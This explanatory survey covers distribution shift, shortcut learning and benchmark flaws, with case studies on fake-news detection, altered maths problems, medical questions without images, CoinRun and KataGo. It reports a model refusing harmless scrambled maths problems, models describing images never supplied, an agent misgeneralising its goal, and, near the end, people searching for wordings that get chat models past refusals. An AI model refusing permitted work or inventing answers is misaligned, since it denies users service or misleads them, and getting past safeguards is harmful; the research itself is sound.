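*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) created single and combined shifts in datasets with several labelled attributes and ran 100,000 experiments. Combined shifts were harder than single ones. Shortcut correlations harmed performance more than either entirely new settings or a shortage of some kinds of image. Simple image transformations and pretraining on other data improved generalisation, while more complex models had limited benefits. These improvements agree with the results for AutoAugment and larger datasets, both of which expose a model to more kinds of variation. The study did not cover adversarial attacks.

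## What benchmark accuracy can hide

A training method can change which features a model relies on while barely changing its benchmark score. This is an identification problem. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if knowing the data's full distribution would determine it. With unlimited test examples from $P$, an engineer would know a model's expected error exactly. But many decision rules can have the same expected error, so the engineer could not tell from it which one the model has learned.

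### Equal scores from different rules

Suppose a model predicts a number from two sensor readings with the rule $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. In the data the two readings are always equal, and the correct answer is their common value. Any weights that add up to 1 then give perfect predictions, and more data from the same distribution would never distinguish between them. If the second sensor breaks and reads zero, a model with all its weight on $x_1$ is still correct, one with equal weights predicts half the correct value, and one with all its weight on $x_2$ predicts zero.

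Two classifiers can also get the same score while giving different answers. If each is 90% accurate and they never err on the same input, they disagree on 20% of the inputs. Comparing their answers on each input would reveal the disagreement.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Engineers often treat such models as interchangeable. To test this, D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in the random seed, which sets, for example, a network's starting parameters. They compared these models on stress tests of behaviour that the ordinary test does not measure.

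Fifty ResNet-50 networks all scored about 75.9% on ImageNet, but their accuracy varied far more on artificially corrupted images. Copies of the language model BERT scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on a standard test of natural language inference, but in a test of gender stereotypes, the correlation between their associations for occupations and real employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. D'Amour and colleagues found similar divergence in medical models, including networks that grade eye disease, which were tested on photographs from a type of camera not used in training.

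An engineer who picks one of the 50 image networks by its ImageNet score therefore learns almost nothing about how well it handles corrupted images. Even if runs with different seeds agree, they might all have learned the same shortcut. In the earlier waterbird example, the background rule scores 95% and the bird rule 90%, so a procedure that always finds the highest-scoring rule would return the shortcut every time. Underspecification means that the data and training procedure do not determine which rule the model learns, whereas a shortcut is a particular rule that the designers do not want.

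### When old accuracy predicts new accuracy

Many rules can have the same score in principle, but the rules that training finds in practice may be much more alike. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 models on old and new data. For many shifts, one accuracy predicted the other almost perfectly once both were on a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%:

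$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_Q(f)) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_P(f)) + b$$

Here $\Phi$ is again the cumulative probability of a standard normal variable, and $a$ and $b$ are the same for every model. For example, with $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, models that score 80%, 90% and 95% on the old data would score about 63%, 78% and 87% on the new data. Every model loses accuracy, but the ranking stays the same.

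The table gives some of the results. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in new accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Old data | New data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the data collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
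| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The models ranged from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. On CIFAR-10, changing the model's size, the length of training or the number of training images moved models along the line but not off it. Theory does not predict this regularity, since bounds like that of Ben-David and colleagues allow accuracy on new data to vary widely.

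Given these results, if a planned use resembles one of these shifts, it is reasonable to choose the model with the best i.i.d. score, and improving that score will probably help in use too. The trend also serves as the baseline for measuring effective robustness. But it does not show that the models learned the intended rule. Models that all depend on the same shortcut to a similar degree could also lie on a line, even if they all lost a lot of accuracy under the shift.

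Miller and colleagues also found that the relationship was much weaker for some corruptions of CIFAR-10 images, notably Gaussian noise. In the WILDS task of finding tumours in tissue slides, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. The spread remained when the team averaged each model over ten training runs, so random seeds alone do not explain it. Strong data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images, reduced the spread but did not remove it.

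### Wrong labels can reverse the trend

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found conditions under which models that do better on the old data do worse on the new data. In their experiments, this reversal required wrong training labels, a model that fits those labels exactly, and shortcut features whose link to the label weakens in the new data.

Researchers trained networks on coloured digits until the networks made no training errors. Accuracy on the old and new distributions rose together when few labels were wrong, but the correlation became negative when many were. The researchers then trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region of the world predicted the label. The correlation was again negative when they corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 and the models fitted all of them. It was positive without the wrong labels, and positive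 but weaker when early stopping or stronger regularisation kept models from memorising every label.

A linear model shows how this can happen. To fit a wrong label, the model has to give weight to nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task but distinguish one example from another. Each weight may do little harm on the old data, but a shift can move many nuisance features at once. Suppose $k$ of them have weights of size between $\tau$ and $M$, and the shift lowers the model's output by at least $\gamma$ per unit of weight on average, with random variation of size $\sigma$ in each feature. Let $C$ be the highest output for any input before the shift. If $C$ is at most $k\tau\gamma$, an input that the model correctly classified as positive becomes an error with probability at least

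$$1-e^{-\Gamma},\qquad \Gamma=\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma-C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}$$

With $\tau = M = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.5$, $\sigma = 1$ and $C = 2$, this minimum is 22% for 50 nuisance features and 99% for 100. The effects add up much as the small shifts did in the sensor example, but nobody searched for these effects.

More data does not solve the problem, because at a fixed rate of labelling mistakes, a larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorise. In simulations by Sanyal and colleagues, adding examples always raised accuracy on the old distribution but lowered it on the new one when some labels were wrong. The satellite experiment corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5, which is extreme, so it shows that a reversal is possible but not that it is common. It still gives engineers a reason to check label quality and to be wary of models that fit doubtful labels perfectly.

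The line also bends when a shortcut affects groups differently. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found a moon-shaped relationship between accuracies on different subpopulations. Some methods estimate accuracy on unlabeled new data by measuring how often models agree with each other. Agreement follows nearly the same pattern as accuracy when there is no shortcut, but lies above it when there is one, so these estimates can be too optimistic. *ODP Bench* (2025) tested methods for predicting accuracy on new data and found that most did well on artificial corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts.

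### Benchmarks and averages that conceal shortcuts

If models often rely on shortcuts, it is puzzling that models that score higher on old data regularly score higher on new data too. A related puzzle comes from domain generalisation, the study of how to train models for settings absent from their training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced the DomainBed benchmark in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* and found that carefully run ordinary training matched the best specialised methods across the benchmark's datasets.

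Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, attribute both findings to the choice of test data. They derive the conditions a shift must meet to reveal reliance on shortcut features, and show that the usual trend disappears when a shift meets them. Most leading benchmarks still show the trend, which suggests they are unsuitable for testing this kind of robustness. The team recommends instead drawing tests from events that change real-world correlations, such as a pandemic.

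The waterbird example shows that testing on a different distribution may not expose a shortcut. In a new test set where the background matches the label in 93% of photographs instead of 95%, the background rule is still 3 points more accurate than the bird rule. On a benchmark with such a mild shift, a method that removed the shortcut would appear to make the model worse.

Average accuracy can hide failures on the harmful cases even when the test set includes them. The invented example below compares three models on a new test set with 80% familiar cases and 20% cases where a shortcut misleads.

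| Model | Old data | New data, familiar cases | New data, misleading cases | New data, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 50% | 74.0% |
| B | 85% | 86% | 40% | 76.8% |
| C | 90% | 92% | 30% | 79.6% |

Model C is best on the old data and best on average on the new data, but worst on the misleading cases. Its gain on familiar cases outweighs its loss on misleading ones because familiar cases are four times as common.

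Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched real benchmarks for such cases. For each dataset, they trained hundreds or thousands of models and recorded which new examples each model got right. They then used an optimisation procedure to select a subset of a given size on which accuracy correlated as negatively as possible with accuracy on the old data. They measured the final correlation on models not used in the selection.

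The chest X-ray models were trained on four collections of images and tested on a fifth, where they classified each image as normal or abnormal. Across models, accuracy on the original collections and accuracy on the full fifth collection had a correlation of +0.86. On a selected subset of 55,000 of the fifth collection's 71,433 images, the correlation was −0.60. The next table gives the largest subset of each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

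| New data | Size | Largest subset with the opposite trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tissue slides, one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Tissue slides, another new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

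The controls matter because an optimiser choosing among tens of thousands of examples might find almost any pattern. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the selected subsets are not simply the hardest cases. The negative trend in the X-ray data weakened but persisted when the models used for selection had entirely different architectures from those used for testing. In the wildlife data, the selected photographs included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the rest looked more like the training images, with bobcats centred in daylight.

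These controls are good evidence that the opposite trends are real, but weaker evidence that shortcuts cause them. If two hospitals labelled some conditions differently, a model that had learned the first hospital's convention more exactly would do worse on those cases at the second. This concept shift could produce the same negative correlation without a shortcut. The control using the most misclassified examples addresses random labelling errors but not such systematic differences. Salaudeen and colleagues also acknowledge the view that a correlation that holds in aggregate is not spurious, but they answer that it still harms the people in the affected subset.

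### Hiding part of the input

Some checks on a benchmark take only minutes. One is to train a model on part of the input that should not be enough to solve the task. In natural language inference, the correct answer depends on how two sentences are related. But Gururangan and colleagues (2018) found that models given only the second sentence did much better than chance (recounted in Verma, 2026, *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*), so the wording of that sentence must contain clues to the label.

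The same check works for other kinds of input. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) examines reward models, which score answers to imitate human preferences, for questions that include pictures. Models that saw only the text scored well on the i.i.d. test but generalised poorly to other datasets. A training method that discouraged text-only shortcuts raised average accuracy across six out-of-distribution tests from 68.1% to 78.5%.

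If a model scores well when given only part of the input, that part contains a usable shortcut, but a model given the full input may not use it. This test cannot detect shortcuts that combine the parts, so a low score does not rule them out. For example, the word-overlap rule that HANS exposes requires both sentences.

### An audit of a fake-news benchmark

Verma used such checks to audit a popular collection of real and fake news articles. Published accuracies on this collection are routinely about 99%. The 21,417 real articles all come from Reuters, and the 23,481 fake ones come from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. A model can therefore separate the two classes using the publisher's style rather than the truth of the articles.

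The audit used simple linear classifiers based on word frequencies to make the effect of each change to the data easy to trace. It scored them by F1, which penalises both missed fakes and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect model.

| Input to the classifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| Only the topic label, with no article text | 1.000 |
| Title and text, uncleaned | 0.994 |
| Duplicates removed | 0.987 |
| Agency name removed | 0.989 |
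| Duplicates and agency name removed | 0.981 |

The topic label is enough to tell real articles from fake ones because the two groups share no labels. The name "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Yet removing the name and the duplicates lowered the score by only 1.2 points, because the publisher's style shows throughout the text. "Said" and the names of weekdays pointed to real news, while "video" and "featured image" pointed to fake news. Deleting the 1,000 most informative words still left an F1 of 0.926, and training on only 543 articles gave 0.933.

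Verma tested whether the learned rule would work elsewhere, first on topics absent from training and, separately, on later articles. Fake articles were much rarer in both tests, which lowers F1 even if the model separates the classes equally well. Verma therefore also recalculated F1 with the original share of fake articles. Verma then repeated the tests with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

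| Test articles | Share that are fake | Linear model, F1 | Linear model, original share | DistilBERT, F1 | DistilBERT, original share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 46.1% | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| New topics | 11.9% | 0.807 | 0.943 | 0.259 | 0.689 |
| Later articles | 11.3% | 0.977 | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.999 |

A drop in a score can exaggerate how much worse a model has become at separating the classes. On new topics, the linear model's average precision fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475, mostly because the share of fakes changed. Average precision tends to fall when fakes become rarer, but Verma attributes the whole drop to a loss in the ability to separate the classes. AUC, which does not depend on the share of fakes, fell only from 0.9995 to 0.9872.

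DistilBERT did better on the random split but much worse on new topics, where it labelled almost everything fake. Five training runs with different seeds gave similar results. The model in the table had an F1 of 0.9995 on held-out articles from the training topics, so ordinary validation did not reveal the problem. The test on later articles did not reveal it either, presumably because publishers had kept the same house style. Testing on later data can seem realistic even when the shortcut still works.

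Finally, the audit applied the models to LIAR, a separate set of short political statements fact-checked by PolitiFact. AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, close to guessing, and every model was less accurate than always answering "real". This is strong evidence that the 99% does not measure a general ability to detect falsehood. The test does not isolate the effect of the publisher, because the texts also differ in length, averaging 18 words in LIAR and about 415 in the news articles.

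### Shortcuts, leaked test items and duplicates

The audit also shows why an inflated score is not always evidence of a shortcut. The publisher's style is a real pattern in the benchmark's distribution, so a fresh sample of Reuters articles and articles from the same websites would give almost the same high score. The score correctly estimates accuracy on that distribution, and the mistake is reading it as a measure of how well the model judges truth.

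Contamination occurs when a model has trained on the test items. The model may then recall the answers, and its score overestimates its accuracy even on the benchmark's own distribution. New items from the same source would reveal contamination but not a shortcut. Contamination is hard to rule out for models trained on large parts of the web. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested models that handle both images and text on the subsets they had selected, the correlations were positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. They declined to interpret this as robustness, partly because the models might have trained on these public datasets.

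If a collection contains duplicates, even a correctly done random split can put one copy in the training set and another in the test set. In the fake-news collection, 1,739 of 8,978 test articles (19.4%) also appeared word for word in the training set. The audit covered only exact copies, so the true overlap may be larger.

If a share $c$ of the test items has leaked and the model gets all of these right, a model with true accuracy $a$ will score

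$$c + (1-c)\,a$$

which is $c(1-a)$ too high. With $c = 0.194$, a model with a true accuracy of 60% would score about 68%, but one with a true accuracy of 98% would gain only 0.4 points. This helps explain why removing so many duplicates hardly changed the fake-news scores. The shortcut already gave the right answer for nearly every article, so memorising articles could add little. A small drop after cleaning is therefore not evidence that a benchmark is sound.

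Repeated items inflate a benchmark score when they are more common in the benchmark than in use. They are not always a fault, though. Spammers send the same message many times, so memorizing old messages helps a spam filter classify future mail.

### What a benchmark report should add

A benchmark report should give the partial-input score and the share of duplicates next to the headline accuracy, because both are easy to obtain. Results from several random seeds, on both stress tests and the ordinary test, would show how far the training procedure determines a model's behaviour, but would not expose a shortcut that every run learns.

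Worst-group accuracy reveals failures that an average hides, but only for groups that someone has defined. It can also mislead when groups are small. If a model is truly 90% accurate on each of 100 groups, and the test has 100 examples per group, the lowest group score will typically be around 82% by chance alone. A report should therefore state the size of each group and the uncertainty of its score, and ideally confirm the worst result on new examples.

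Matched contrast pairs test whether a model relies on a particular feature. The two examples in each pair share one property and differ in another, and the model gets credit only if it classifies both examples correctly. If each pair shows a waterbird and a landbird on the same background, a rule that uses only the background gets half the photographs right but none of the pairs. A rule that uses the bird, with 90% accuracy and independent errors, gets 81% of the pairs right. Like the edited X-rays discussed earlier, these pairs test only the features that someone thought to vary.

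Where tampering is a concern, a report should also give robust accuracy, along with the threat model and the attack the testers used. Without certificates, this figure is only an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, and it doesn't measure accuracy under other alterations or at a new hospital. A model can also score high by relying on a shortcut, as with the tinted images.

A report should also include results from at least one other source of data and describe how that source differs. If the new source shares the shortcut, as later articles from the same publishers did, a good result is weak evidence. Hullman and colleagues observe that machine-learning papers imply that their results hold beyond the dataset studied, but often leave so much unspecified that nobody can refute the claim. For example, "detects fake news with 99% accuracy" has this problem, but another researcher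 could test the claim if it were narrowed to "distinguishes Reuters articles from articles on these websites with 99% accuracy".

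## Hard cases in language models and game-playing agents

The definitions of the three failures still apply to language models and game-playing agents, but it is harder to check whether a particular failure fits them. The builders of a bird classifier can list its training photographs, while companies seldom disclose what their language models trained on, and some game-playing programs generate their own training data.

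### What "in distribution" means for a language model

A language model first trains on a vast mixture of text and then on smaller collections of instructions and example answers. The mixture defines a distribution $P$ that outsiders don't know. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that truly out-of-distribution data is hard to define for such models. Almost any text could have appeared somewhere on the internet, so it is more useful to ask how common similar texts were in training.

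Typing errors are ordinary for a commercial chat model, so to get a clear case of distribution shift, the same paper uses a small model trained from scratch on simple stories that GPT-4 wrote. Because these stories contain almost no spelling mistakes, a test story with typing errors is out of distribution for the small model.

A model can also fail on familiar material. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 5+8=13, called the sum incorrect and then gave 13 as the right answer. It rejected most small sums this way. Arithmetic this simple must be common in its training data, so unfamiliar content is an unlikely cause.

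The input text is only part of what can shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a language-model benchmark as a distribution over prompts, formats, scoring rules and judges. A model may therefore lose points because it words its answer in a way the scoring program doesn't recognise.

Researchers who cannot see the training data have some workable substitutes. One is to measure how probable the model itself finds a text. Models process text in short pieces called tokens, and the log-probability of a text $x$ is

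$$\log p(x)=\sum_t \log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is its $t$-th token. Texts that the model has trained on tend to score higher, but so do texts that are simply predictable.

Researchers can also rule out memorised answers by using questions written after a model finished training. These questions cannot have been in the training data, but thousands of similar ones may have been.

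The last substitute is a controlled variant of a question, which works like the edited X-rays discussed earlier. It measures the effect of one change even if nobody knows how common either version was in training.

### School mathematics with altered questions

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the same style, to test whether models had memorised GSM8K. Other people who were shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set was no harder.

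Accuracy dropped by up to 8% on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K test questions tended to drop more (Spearman's $r^2 = 0.36$), which suggests partial memorisation. The leading models of 2024 did about equally well on both sets. Phi-2, a small model that dropped 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems.

Because the two sets match so closely, these losses are mostly evidence of contamination, rather than of a distribution shift or a shortcut. If many of the new problems had been harder for people, a shift would be the better explanation.

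In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used controlled variants instead. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each one with 50 sets of names and numbers, which gave 5,000 questions. They also made harder versions with additional conditions, and versions with a clause that seems relevant but does not affect the answer. The table gives the accuracy of five of the 25 models they tested.

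| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically. The results for new names and numbers support this only weakly. The statistical test behind them treats the score on the 100 original problems as exact, although an accuracy of 87% on 100 problems has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the differences would not be significant under a test that some critics prefer.

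Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated this part of the study with 20 of the models and allowed for some templates being harder than others. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for the larger numbers removed the effect in four of those eight. Phi-2 no longer showed a significant drop when it wrote a program to do the arithmetic, so its drop was probably due to calculation errors. However, with only 100 templates, a real drop can easily fail to reach significance.

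The irrelevant clauses caused much larger drops. In one question, a boy picks kiwis over three days, and five of Sunday's are slightly smaller than average. Two of the models subtracted those five from the total. Most school problems contain only the numbers the solution needs, so the rule "use every number" works well on GSM8K. That rule is a shortcut, and the irrelevant clause is a shift that exposes it. The wrong answers match what the rule would produce, much as the errors on HANS matched the word-overlap rule. Nobody had optimised the clauses against a particular model, so this is not an adversarial attack.

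In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) used their own version of the irrelevant-clause test to look for the internal cause of Llama-3.3-70B's failures. They copied the model's internal values from one question into its processing of another and observed how the output changed. By layer 36 of 80, the model had formed a plan of which operations to perform, and around layer 40 it filled in the numbers. The irrelevant clause disrupted the planning. Strengthening a small group of components that opposed the wrong plan corrected about half of the failures. These results fit a narrow shortcut in choosing operations better than they fit the broad claim that the model only matches surface patterns.

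Some of these errors may come from ambiguous questions. One problem asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins, and mentions that the buyers plan to donate a few of each, so a reader could reasonably assume that the donation matters. If people often subtracted the donated items, as the models did, the intended answers would be partly at fault. The shortcut explanation would also be doubtful if models still made these errors after training on many problems with unneeded numbers.

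Newer models do much better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) added irrelevant sentences to the same 100 original problems. The scores in the table below give more weight to heavily altered questions.

| Model | Original problems | With irrelevant sentences |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 94.7% |
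| GPT-4o-mini | 89.3% | 68.3% |

The weakness has almost disappeared in the first two models, although the added sentences differ from those of 2024 and may be less misleading. All three models still have a related weakness with questions that rest on an impossible premise, detecting the problem only 7–8% of the time and usually calculating an answer anyway.

Changes to a problem still lower accuracy for small models and on harder problems. In *DAGGER* (2026), models trained for step-by-step reasoning lost 14 to 20 points when word problems contained distracting information. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that frontier models are still less accurate on altered versions of competition problems.

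Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, rewrote competition problems in 13 unusual ways, such as reversing the order of the words or alternating the words of two problems, and explained nearly all of the transformations to the models. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about 50% for two smaller open-weight models. These tests are extreme synthetic shifts, so they provide little evidence about the effect of irrelevant clauses, but they show that the strongest models no longer depend much on a familiar format.

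### Medical questions without the image

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested models on questions from two medical benchmarks, named after the journals NEJM and JAMA, with and without the accompanying images. They also selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Guessing would score 20% on these.

| Questions | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
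|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM, with image | 80.9% | 80.0% | 80.9% |
| NEJM, without image | 67.6% | 65.0% | 67.0% |
| JAMA, with image | 86.6% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| JAMA, without image | 82.9% | 74.9% | 82.7% |
| 175 selected questions, with image | 66.3% | 67.4% | 61.7% |
| 175 selected questions, without image | 37.7% | 37.1% | 37.7% |

A model may score well without the image for a legitimate reason. The questions include a short case history, which a doctor would also use, and some histories may be enough for a diagnosis. The results on the 175 selected questions suggest a shortcut more strongly. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%. The original options must therefore have helped it find the answer, perhaps because it had memorised some of the questions. With the image, the same replacement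 made the task easier, and accuracy rose to 90.9%.

Gu and colleagues tested whether models rely on the text even when they receive the image. In 40 questions, they replaced each image with one that matched a different answer option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. Reliance on the text could explain the drop, but the new images may also have been harder to interpret.

*PathoJev* (2026) describes a cleaner test for models that examine tissue slides, using matched pairs in which the same statement is true of one slide and false of the other. A text-only model had an AUC of 0.511. Two models that saw the slides had AUCs of 0.728 and 0.729, so they used the images, though far from perfectly.

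The same two models scored 94.6% and 95.1% on PathVQA, an ordinary pathology benchmark. Without images, the smaller model fell to 62.1% while the larger one still scored 86.2%, a difference that was not visible in their scores with images.

Models released since the 2025 tests have the same problem. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models on six medical and general benchmarks. They report that the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average when the images were missing. They also report a larger drop for Gemini 3 Pro on one medical benchmark, from 78% of questions answered correctly with images to 38% without them.

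Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat every leading model they compared it with and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average, without seeing any X-rays. This is very strong evidence that the answers can be predicted from the wording of the questions.

Their remedy is to delete every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in three benchmarks. On the remaining microscopy questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The new score exaggerates the problem, because the filter also removes questions that a model got right by luck. A model that gave the same answers with and without images would score zero on the filtered set, which is worse than guessing.

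How much a model needs the image depends heavily on the benchmark. In preliminary tests of five models in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), images added 1.2 percentage points of accuracy on a medical benchmark and 77.3 on questions about documents. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), the model LLaVA's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about pictures fell from 94% to 50%, no better than guessing.

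The medical results are therefore best described as evidence of a shortcut that the benchmarks allow and models use to an unknown extent. If models did as well on pairs with identical text as on ordinary questions, the benchmarks would still be flawed, but there would be little reason to think the models rely on the shortcut.

A missing image can also be a real distribution shift, for instance when an upload fails. When Asadi and colleagues asked about images they had not supplied, the models confidently described them more than 60% of the time on average. GPT-4o, an older model, scored only 3.4% on the 175 selected questions without their images because it often refused to answer, which is the safer behaviour.

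### The agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun is a video game used to study reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the agent received 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and often missed the coin.

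Going to the coin and going to the end earn exactly the same reward in every training level, so the reward cannot teach the agent which one its designers want. Suppose the coin is somewhere else in a share $p$ of the training levels, and an agent that always runs to the end misses it in a share $m$ of those. That agent then loses an average of

$$10\,p\,m$$

points per level. If $p$ is 2% and $m$ is 50%, the loss is only 0.1 points out of 10, but it gives training a reason to prefer the coin.

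The researchers found that agents missed the coin less often when more of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that a little variety can be enough, because agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to reach coins anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent overcame the problem by continuing to learn in the changed levels without any rewards.

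CoinRun is a clear case of distribution shift exposing a shortcut. The failure is not adversarial, because nobody searched for levels that would defeat the agent. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation because the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. If the agent had also started running into enemies when the coin moved, a general loss of ability under the shift would be a better explanation. The classification would also change if the agent could not recognise a coin away from the wall at the end of the level.

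### The Go program that loses to a weak opponent

KataGo plays the board game Go better than any human. It learned mainly by playing against itself, so its training distribution consists largely of positions that its own style of play produces. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program to beat it. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it does not play Go well in general.

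The best-known winning pattern gets KataGo to surround a small group of the opponent's stones. The opponent then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from outside, and KataGo does not respond to the danger until it is too late to save them. Human experts have learned to win this way without a computer's help. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs that it had not been trained against.

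This is adversarial vulnerability with an unusual threat model. The attacker may make any legal move, instead of a small change to an image. KataGo's robustness can be written as its chance of winning against the worst opponent $\pi$ that follows the rules:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\Pr(\text{KataGo beats }\pi)$$

KataGo wins less than 3% of its games against the attack, even though its average result against ordinary opponents is excellent. Changed labels are not a problem here, because the rules determine who is winning in any position, however strange.

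The attack also causes a covariate shift, since it leads to positions that were rare in KataGo's games against itself. A lack of examples is probably not the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained on positions from the attack. A 2024 follow-up, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, including repeated rounds of such training and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three, mostly with variations on the same pattern.

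One pattern persists, which suggests that KataGo may judge the safety of surrounded groups by a shortcut that works in normal games. Confirming this would require evidence of how the network evaluates such groups. If weak players who made random, unusual moves won just as often, KataGo would be failing on unfamiliar positions in general, and it would be wrong to call the failure adversarial vulnerability.

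Human players can copy the pattern without searching for it, because a program has already found it. Their games resemble a test on saved adversarial images. They exploit the same vulnerability as the program, but a defence that only recognises the known pattern might stop them and still lose to a new search.

### Attacks on chat models' safeguards

Some people try to word requests so that a chat model gives answers its developers trained it to refuse. *At the Edge of Understanding* treats these requests as one form of out-of-distribution input, but how to classify a request depends on how it arose as well as on its text. If someone tried many wordings against the model and kept one that worked, they carried out an adversarial search. If thousands of others then copy that wording, the developers face a shift in the requests they receive. If a user happens to write it without meaning to cause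 an error, it is a rare ordinary input.

The distinction matters because a failure rate measured on randomly sampled requests does not apply to someone who keeps trying. Records of repeated attempts would be evidence that someone searched for a request that makes the model fail, which the wording of the final request cannot show.

Safeguards can also fail on harmless inputs that look unusual. In tests by Golikov and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 lost an average of 52% of its accuracy on the rewritten mathematics problems, mostly because it refused to answer. The researchers suspect that its safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attack. If so, a defence against adversarial attacks caused a failure under distribution shift, on problems that nobody had designed to get past the safeguards.
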